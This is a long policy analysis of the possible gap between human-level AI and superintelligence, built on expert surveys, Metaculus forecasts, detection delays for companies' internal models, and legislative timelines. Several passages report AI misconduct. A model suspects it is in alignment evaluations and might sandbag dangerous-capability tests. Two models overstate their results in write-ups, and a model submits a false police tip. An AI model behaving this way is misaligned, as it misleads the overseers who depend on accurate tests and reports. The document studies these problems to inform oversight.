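The models depend heavily on guesses by a small group of people who know each other's work. Surveys collect guesses from hundreds of AI researchers, and forecasting sites collect them from anyone who wants to take part. Most surveys ask only when human-level AI will arrive, but a few have also asked how long superintelligence would take after that.

### Researchers' answers from 2012 to 2023

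*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The survey counted an AI as human-level if it could do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human". It asked respondents to assume that such an AI would exist at some point, and to give the probability that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years and within 30 years after that. The table gives the median answers.

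| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
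| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% is well above the figures for three of the four groups because 42% of the replies came from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were by far the most confident. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI. Their median answer was a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI.

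Sceptics may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them to respond. Only three did, which was too few to show whether non-respondents had different views. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to find out what experts believed, not to produce well-founded predictions.

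AI Impacts asked about the same two intervals in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but it defines human-level AI as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first of these surveys, acknowledges that this is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's definition. The end point is also more demanding, because AI must become vastly better than humans in all professions, not just most.

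The respondents were researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in one leading journal. In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied, or about 22%, according to the blog Slate Star Codex. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. Although 2,778 people took part, each of them saw only some of the questions, and just 281 answered the one about superintelligence within two years. Grace and colleagues give these medians:

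| Statement | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is vastly better than humans 2 years after human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 30 years after human-level AI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Technological progress is dramatically faster 2 years after human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Technological progress is dramatically faster 30 years after human-level AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
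| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The argument in the last row is that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong.

These answers hardly changed in seven years, even though the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. Respondents may have had good reason to change one forecast and not the other, because ChatGPT gave them evidence that human-level AI might come sooner but much less evidence about what would happen afterwards.

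The 30-year answers are harder to make sense of. Respondents gave an 80% chance of dramatically faster technological progress by then, but a 60% chance of AI that is vastly better than people. Together, these answers would imply at least a 20% chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically without AI becoming vastly better than people. But different people answered the two questions, so any one respondent may not have believed this.

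All of these results are at least three years old. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran a fourth in 2024. In October 2025, she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the method that its results were "coming soon".

### Current forecasts of the gap

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, a user called casens asked how many months would pass between the creation of a weak form of artificial general intelligence and the first superintelligent AI (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, 2021). By the second half of 2026, 357 people had made forecasts, and Metaculus showed a median of 28.1 months. The combined forecast gave a 25% chance of less than 8.5 months and a 25% chance of more than 117 months, or nearly ten years.

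The median on casens's Metaculus question has fallen by a third since November 2024, when it was 42.2 months. Most of the drop happened by mid-2025, when the median was 29.9 months. It rose to 32.6 months in October and then fell again. The number of forecasters grew from 283 to 357 over the whole period, so some of the change may come from new people joining rather than existing forecasters changing their minds.

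The interval starts when an AI passes a Turing test, in which it must converse like a person, and completes three narrow tasks. An AI could do all this and still be unable to replace a programmer. The interval ends when an AI can, with at most seven days of learning, match or beat the best humans at any task that people could perform in 2021. The tasks include cooking and professional sport, though the AI may design robots to do them.

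This period probably starts before the Automated Coder, and the physical tasks could delay its end. But to end it, an AI only has to equal the best humans, while superintelligence as defined here means being much better than them. Nobody can tell from the 28 months alone how much these differences add or subtract.

Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) is about a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions rather than acting in the world. In October 2025 the median forecast was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter than for an AI that could do everything, including physical tasks. Physical tasks may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of forecasters were not the same.

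Metaculus's forecasts also don't fit together very well. Its median date for the weak form of general AI is September 2027, and its median for a stronger form is November 2030, 38 months later. Adding the 28-month estimate for superintelligence to the first date would put an AI able to match the best humans at everything in January 2030, ten months before the stronger form of general AI. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because subtracting medians exaggerates the usual gap between the two forms, and about 1,900 people forecast the stronger form compared with 357 for superintelligence. It is still a reason not to treat 28 months as a precise estimate.

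Metaculus forecasters also get little feedback on this question. It can stay open until 2150, and nobody will learn how accurate the forecasts were until superintelligence exists.

### Why the 2050 forecast doesn't measure the window

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts that look much longer. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

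The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047. The middle half of the experts' forecast ran from 2039 to 2065.

These dates are only for general AI, so we can't use them to estimate how long after it superintelligence would arrive. Two experts who both expect general AI in 2050 would give the institute the same answer, even if one expected superintelligence in 2051 and the other in 2080. We can't take the superintelligence date from someone else's forecast either. In early 2026, Eli Lifland's median for superintelligence was about 2036, which is 14 years before the panel's date for general AI.

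The 2050 date is also conditional on general AI arriving this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would reach an overall 50% chance only when the conditional forecast reached 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057.

The institute asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that general AI exists. Panellists might take years to agree about a system that plainly met the criteria, or never agree. titotal has criticised the institute for reporting forecasts of what panellists will say as if they were probabilities of AI progress, and thinks many respondents probably misread the question. The institute updated its description of the question but maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings.

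In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AI research and development, partly to learn whether experts expected AI to speed up its own progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results, which cover benchmark scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, but not the time to superintelligence. A pilot study by METR (2025) and the institute came closer to the subject by asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if AI systems achieved certain results on tests of research ability. Their answers concern the pace of progress after a milestone, but 18 people are too few to represent expert opinion.

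### How far to trust the answers

The AI Futures Project's forecasters say that experts are nowhere near a consensus and that most don't seem to have thought much about forecasting general AI. Grace and colleagues also caution that they surveyed experts in AI research and know of no unusual forecasting skill among them.

The effect of wording supports this caution. In the 2023 survey, the date for human-level AI was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. The median time until human-level AI was 17 years among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 among those who were given years and asked for probabilities.

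This second effect matters for the window because Müller and Bostrom and AI Impacts both gave respondents fixed periods, 2 and 30 years, and asked for probabilities. If the same bias applies to the gap, respondents asked for a number of years would have given a shorter one. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of question is more accurate, so the effect doesn't prove that the survey answers are too long, but a different questionnaire could have produced a very different window from the same people.

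Experts have also tended to underestimate AI progress over short periods. In the institute's late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One commenter noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, when earlier models had together solved three, so the forecasting error is smaller than the percentages make it seem.

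The panel's next forecast may also have missed, but by less. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

People who underestimate progress before human-level AI may well underestimate it afterwards, and so overestimate the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. But the link is weak, because someone could predict automated coding too late and still be right that a shortage of chips would delay later progress.

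### Surveys and models side by side

The table compares the surveys with the main model-based estimates. The sources define superintelligence somewhat differently, but their starting points differ even more.

| Source | The window starts when AI can | Chance that superintelligence follows |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | do most professions as well as a typical person | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
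| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | pass a Turing test and do three narrow tasks | 25% within 8.5 months, 50% within 28 |
| AI Futures Project's model, 2025 | do all the coding at a leading AI company | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 |
| Lifland's own forecast, 2025 | do all the coding at a leading AI company | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
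| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | replace every researcher at an AI company | about 20% within 1 year |

The largest disagreement is between the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues and the forecasters who build models. The researchers' forecast rises from a 10% chance within 2 years to 60% within 30. It reaches 50% after about 24 years if the probability rises evenly with time, or about 17 if it rises evenly with the logarithm of time. Lifland's median in early 2026 was about two years.

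Accounting for the different starting points makes the disagreement larger. The survey's milestone includes physical work, so on almost any of the models' assumptions it comes well after the Automated Coder, and less progress should remain before superintelligence. Suppose AI takes over coding in 2030, becomes superintelligent in 2033 and masters the last physical jobs in 2036. Superintelligence then arrives three years after the Automated Coder, but three years before the survey's milestone. A researcher who expected this sequence should have given a high probability of superintelligence within two years of the milestone, not 10%.

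Part of the explanation may be the survey's end point, which, read literally, required AI to be vastly better than people even at cutting hair. Some respondents probably also pictured human-level AI as a machine roughly equal to a person, and ignored the parts of the definition about every task and lower cost. This is supported by the fact that Müller and Bostrom's 29 leading experts and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 both gave a 50% chance within 30 years, even though Müller and Bostrom's starting point was much easier to reach.

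The rest is a real disagreement about whether AI research would speed up once AI did it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar split among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers have better information about how much AI already helps with their work, though people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to take those jobs.

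Metaculus's 28 months is close to Lifland's two years, but this is weak confirmation because the starting points differ and many people who forecast superintelligence as a hobby have probably read *AI 2027*. The researchers' 10% covers the two years after a much later milestone than the Automated Coder, and superintelligence might already exist by then. It should therefore not reassure a government that plans to act when the Automated Coder arrives.

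## How long it takes to notice that a threshold has been crossed

The detection lag is the time between AI crossing a threshold and officials with the power to act learning of it. A government that plans to act at the threshold loses this part of the time it has to respond. During the lag, the company that trained the AI uses it internally, tests it and reports the results, and an official has to read, understand and believe the report. In recent cases these steps have taken weeks or months.

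### From internal use to an official's desk

Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, according to the AI Futures Project. For those 42 days Anthropic's researchers could use the model to help build its successor, while people who relied on public announcements didn't know what it could do. A government might hear sooner, but only if the company chooses to brief officials before it tells the public.

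Officials have little chance of finding out by themselves that an internal model has crossed a threshold. Once a company sells a model, customers, researchers and competitors all discover what it can do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders get no such evidence about a model used only inside the company. The model may not have a release date, because the company can keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. Many small improvements could therefore turn an internal system into an Automated Coder without there being a new model to announce.

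Even with testing, it can remain unclear for months whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR was still this uncertain 113 days after 15 July, even though it had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data.

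In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. If a law had taken effect at exactly 2, whether officials thought it applied could have depended on which version they had read.

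Companies can also be slow to notice what their models have done. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) covers the police's complaint that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. A single action on one website should be easier to spot than a gradual change in who does the research. But Anthropic probably watches its models' research ability more closely than their stray web traffic, so the two months are only a rough guide to how long it would take to notice that change.

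### Signs that the window is opening

AI companies now publish several figures that should rise as AI takes over their research. Chan and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

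The first figure can no longer give much warning, because it can rise by less than 20 percentage points more and doesn't distinguish AI that could replace the programmers from AI that writes what they tell it to. The second is much closer to what the milestones describe, but it is changing so fast that an old reading could be badly misleading. In March, AI did about 0.01 units of work under light supervision for every unit that needed more human involvement. By August it did 0.35, or 26% of the total. If the ratio kept growing at the same rate, AI's share would reach about 75% by November. This extrapolates from only two points, and the remaining work may be the hardest to automate. Still, a government with a three-month-old report could believe the share was 26% when it was about three times that.

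OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked less time in total than humans.

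These numbers measure effort, but an agent can spend a day on something useless. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. On this evidence, OpenAI had not reached the Automated Coder by August, let alone full research automation.

AI may already have passed human experts in research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. AI's efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A 2.3-fold lead is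 1.2 doublings, so if the trend was smooth, AI matched the best human attempts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5. Anyone who learned this from *TasteVal* found out at least that long after it happened.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) set two models a harder problem, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This doesn't contradict *TasteVal*, since choosing good experiments for a defined task is only part of inventing a new method, and the models were different. But two officials who had each read only one of the studies would have very different ideas of how close full research automation was.

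METR tried to measure the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

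nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread to which the blogger added a response to METR in late 2026, suggests a more ordinary cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were still too weak. If Anthropic simply got the same benefit from training its models to reason, only later, its faster progress says little about AI doing research.

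Pretraining loss, the most dramatic indicator, has a similar problem. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before further training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

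gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the bend probably reflects a backlog. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Such a catch-up would look like the start of an intelligence explosion for several months and then stop.

Nine months passed between the change in trend and its publication. Faster reporting would have saved only some of that time, because nobody can recognise a new trend from the first model that departs from the old one. Someone has to train several more models before the new trend is clear. Any trigger that depends on the *rate* of progress will therefore be delayed, even if officials can see everything the company sees.

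Loss can also fail to show progress at all. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

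### Why the readings can be wrong

An Automated Coder has to handle projects that last months, and current tests cover only much shorter tasks, so a government could not rely on them to notice its arrival. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours or more, near the top of the range that METR's existing tasks cover. To extend that range, METR needs longer tasks and has to time skilled people doing them. Timing someone on a month-long project takes a month, and the result is more reliable if several people try. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart of task lengths might soon be obsolete. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

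Anthropic's models had become too capable for its autonomy tests by February 2026, so that month's risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its May assessment, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

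Surveys of productivity are just as hard to interpret. In one survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as productive at coding, and seven months later their estimate was four times. The AI Futures Project suspects both figures are too high. It cites a METR study that put the figure at only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its results were too low, though, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

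Even an accurate figure for AI's productivity multiplier wouldn't settle how close the threshold was. Anthropic estimated that productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times larger before AI doubled the overall pace of progress, which suggests a multiplier of around 40. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough. If the true figure were 4, Anthropic would conclude that a doubling was far away, while Greenblatt would conclude that it was imminent.

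Companies also control much of what outsiders can see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment of research acceleration, saying it could help other AI developers. In October 2026 METR published a separate *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a government with only that version would have been more reassured than METR was.

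A test of originality can also stop working once its solution enters the training data. Epoch AI gave its invention problem to two newer models as well, and they did better, but they had already been trained on the human method, so their scores can't show whether they could have invented it. Continued testing requires a steady supply of discoveries that aren't yet in the training data.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and a model that suspects one might behave better than usual. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might do badly on purpose to avoid restrictions. That would be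 worse for a late ban, because a model above the threshold would appear to be below it.

The 96% doesn't show that the model did either of these things. To interpret it, we'd also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it nearly always does, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but the results could be misleading if it suspects a test only when it is being tested. Deliberately poor performance is also harder to hide in daily research, where the company can compare a model's work with that of its predecessors.

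This is a good reason to use company records alongside tests. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of four things: how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research process, how companies divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of staff. The capital share would rise if a company replaced researchers with chips. They think no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so they want several that compensate for each other's weaknesses. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that they don't specify when automation becomes excessive. A government could therefore have all four kinds of information and still not know whether its trigger applied.

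### What companies have to report

Kwon and Casper compared the main laws on advanced AI as they stood in January 2026:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covered if a company uses a model "extensively", which the law doesn't define | Same wording, but only for models with a link to New York | Probably covered when a company puts a model into service for its own use |
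| Routine reports | Confidential summary of risks from internal use every quarter | Same | General safety framework; a detailed report on each model only when it goes on the market |
| Updates | Company decides which changes to a model matter | Same | Required after material changes, which the company identifies |
| Incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risks | Serious incidents throughout a model's life |
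| Register of developers | None | Developers file a statement every two years | Not part of the comparison |

The 72-hour and 15-day deadlines apply to incidents, and crossing a capability threshold isn't one. If a company's AI became able to replace its programmers, nothing would have gone wrong, so neither deadline would apply. In California and New York, the news might appear in the next quarterly summary. If the crossing is equally likely on any day, the wait until the end of the quarter averages six and a half weeks and can be as long as 13, and the company then needs time to write the summary.

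That summary might not mention the crossing, because it has to cover the company's assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, not how much of its research is done by AI. Neither state requires the underlying test results or has an independent way to check the company's account. Chan and colleagues conclude that current rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

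European officials are in a similar position. They can request more documents, but would first have to suspect there was something to ask about. A US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a more extreme version of this weakness. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but its only penalty for an unapproved system is a ban on releasing it outside the company. The ban would not affect a company that used its AI only internally.

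An employee could give warning sooner than any of these reports. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they raise concerns, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The RAISE Act has no equivalent. But a government can't rely on whistleblowers, because they have to recognise what is happening, know that it matters and be willing to risk their careers.

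### A low and a high estimate

The four steps give a rough range for the detection lag if they happen one after another:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The company recognises that its AI has crossed the threshold | 2 weeks | 16 weeks |
| It tells the government | 3 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Independent experts check the claim | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| An official with power to act understands and accepts it | 1 week | 8 weeks |
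| Total | 8 weeks | 49 weeks |

In the low case, the company tests its AI as soon as internal use begins. It reports as quickly as OpenAI did in September, when OpenAI published about three weeks after its latest data. Independent experts already have access to the company, as American nuclear inspectors have to power plants, so they can check the claim without first negotiating access. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. Those auditors could eventually play this role if they get enough access.

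In the high case, the company takes about three and a half months to recognise the crossing, as implied by *TasteVal*. It has just missed a quarterly summary and waits for the next one. The outside check takes 85 days, as long as METR's assessment of Anthropic took from start to publication. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR published the results a week later. Officials then spend two months deciding between conflicting interpretations, such as METR's and nostalgebraist's.

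The figures for the official's step and the two-week figures in the low case are guesses, not based on any published case. The total is more credible than its parts, because real delays have covered a similar range. METR's verdict on the July models took 16 weeks. The change in OpenAI's loss took about nine months to become public, and the acceleration that METR dates to October 2025 took about 13 months. Officials may have heard about some of these privately, which would make the true lag shorter. The lag could be much longer than 49 weeks if a company concealed its results or a model deliberately failed its tests.

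A government could compensate for the delay by setting its trigger below the level that worries it. Daniel Kokotajlo expects the Automated Coder when AI makes programmers 20 times as productive, and he expects the gain over unaided work to double every five months. AI would reach a trigger of 10 times, a gain of 9 instead of 19, a little over five months earlier. Those five months would cover the low estimate of the delay, eight weeks, with about three months to spare, but less than half of the high estimate, 49 weeks. The law would also depend on a productivity multiple for which the available estimates in 2026 ranged from 1.04 to 4.

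## How long legislatures and regulators take to act

Once officials accept that AI has crossed a threshold, they need legal authority to act. If a legislature has to create that authority, four dates matter: when someone formally proposes the law, when the legislature adopts it, when it enters into force, and when companies first have to obey one of its duties. Governments usually celebrate when the law is adopted, but a ban doesn't stop any company's work until the fourth date.

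### Ordinary laws on AI

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In force | First duty | Proposal to first duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | February 2025 | 45 months |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | – | – | – |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 months |
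| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |

The first duties under the EU AI Act were bans on a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Regulators couldn't fine anyone for breaking these bans until August 2025, and they couldn't fine the providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, until August 2026, more than five years after the Act was proposed. Legislators added the specific rules for such models during the negotiations. Most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

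The EU applied the AI Act's bans six months after the Act entered into force, before almost all its other provisions. A company can stop doing something sooner than it can set up a system for documenting and testing its products. A legislature could make a ban on superintelligence apply immediately, which would remove the wait between entry into force and application but would not shorten the negotiation needed to pass the law.

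California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its replacement, SB 53, mainly requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its first duties took effect almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, and it does not let the state block a dangerous model. In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul took six months to sign it, after negotiating changes.

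China's measures took four months. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with other ministries under existing cybersecurity and data laws, so it didn't need a new statute. But the measures cover services offered to the public and exempt research that a company keeps to itself, which is where AI would first reach human level and superintelligence. China has moved much more slowly on a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in June 2023, and China still had not enacted it in December 2026.

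### Congress in December 2026

No US federal law lets the government stop a company from training or using an AI because of the AI's abilities. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), it began as a discussion draft in June 2026, and its sponsors introduced it in July. It would require licensed outside evaluators to assess AI companies and would let the government stop companies from deploying risky models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a separate bill. Some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell want that bill to give the government a larger role in reviewing models.

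This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text within days in the next Congress, but committees and both chambers have to start again.

Federal action could also weaken existing rules before it adds new ones. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Democrats have rejected some earlier proposals partly because they would have overridden state laws, and disputes over this could delay a bill whose safety provisions most members support.

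### The test in Anthropic's bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model without waiting for another law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

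Under the bill, independent evaluators, whom the AI companies may pay, would periodically assess each company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Commerce could then suspend a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend one. According to Transformer, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not suspending the model.

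This test would be a poor trigger for a ban on superintelligence. Suppose an Automated Coder has just replaced a company's programmers. The coder might lead to superintelligence within two years, but it has not brought anyone close to building a biological weapon, and no evaluator could point to 50 likely victims. The government would have to wait for a specific and imminent danger, which may not appear until much later in the window. The 72-hour deadline also starts only when an assessment ends, so it doesn't shorten the assessment.

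Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because in June the government had forced it to withdraw two models without explaining the danger. The company said afterwards that any power to block unsafe models should follow a process "grounded in technical facts". A court-approved suspension would also be harder to overturn than an improvised order. Transformer praises the draft's provisions on automated AI research but still concludes that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

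### Emergency laws

Legislatures can move much faster in a crisis. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance and other police powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. His administration had sent Congress a draft after eight days, and much of it consisted of powers that officials had wanted for years.

Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. Treasury officials had outlined a plan for such a crisis in April, called "Break the Glass". The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected an expanded version on 29 September, share prices fell sharply, and the House passed a revised bill on 3 October. The first money reached the banks on 28 October, 43 days after the bankruptcy. By then the Treasury had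 switched from buying bad mortgage assets to buying shares in the banks, which it could do without a new vote because Congress had worded the law broadly.

The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Officials had adapted it from a bill they had drafted for an influenza pandemic. But Britain had confirmed its first cases on 31 January, 54 days before the Act passed, and the government spent most of that time deciding whether an emergency law was necessary.

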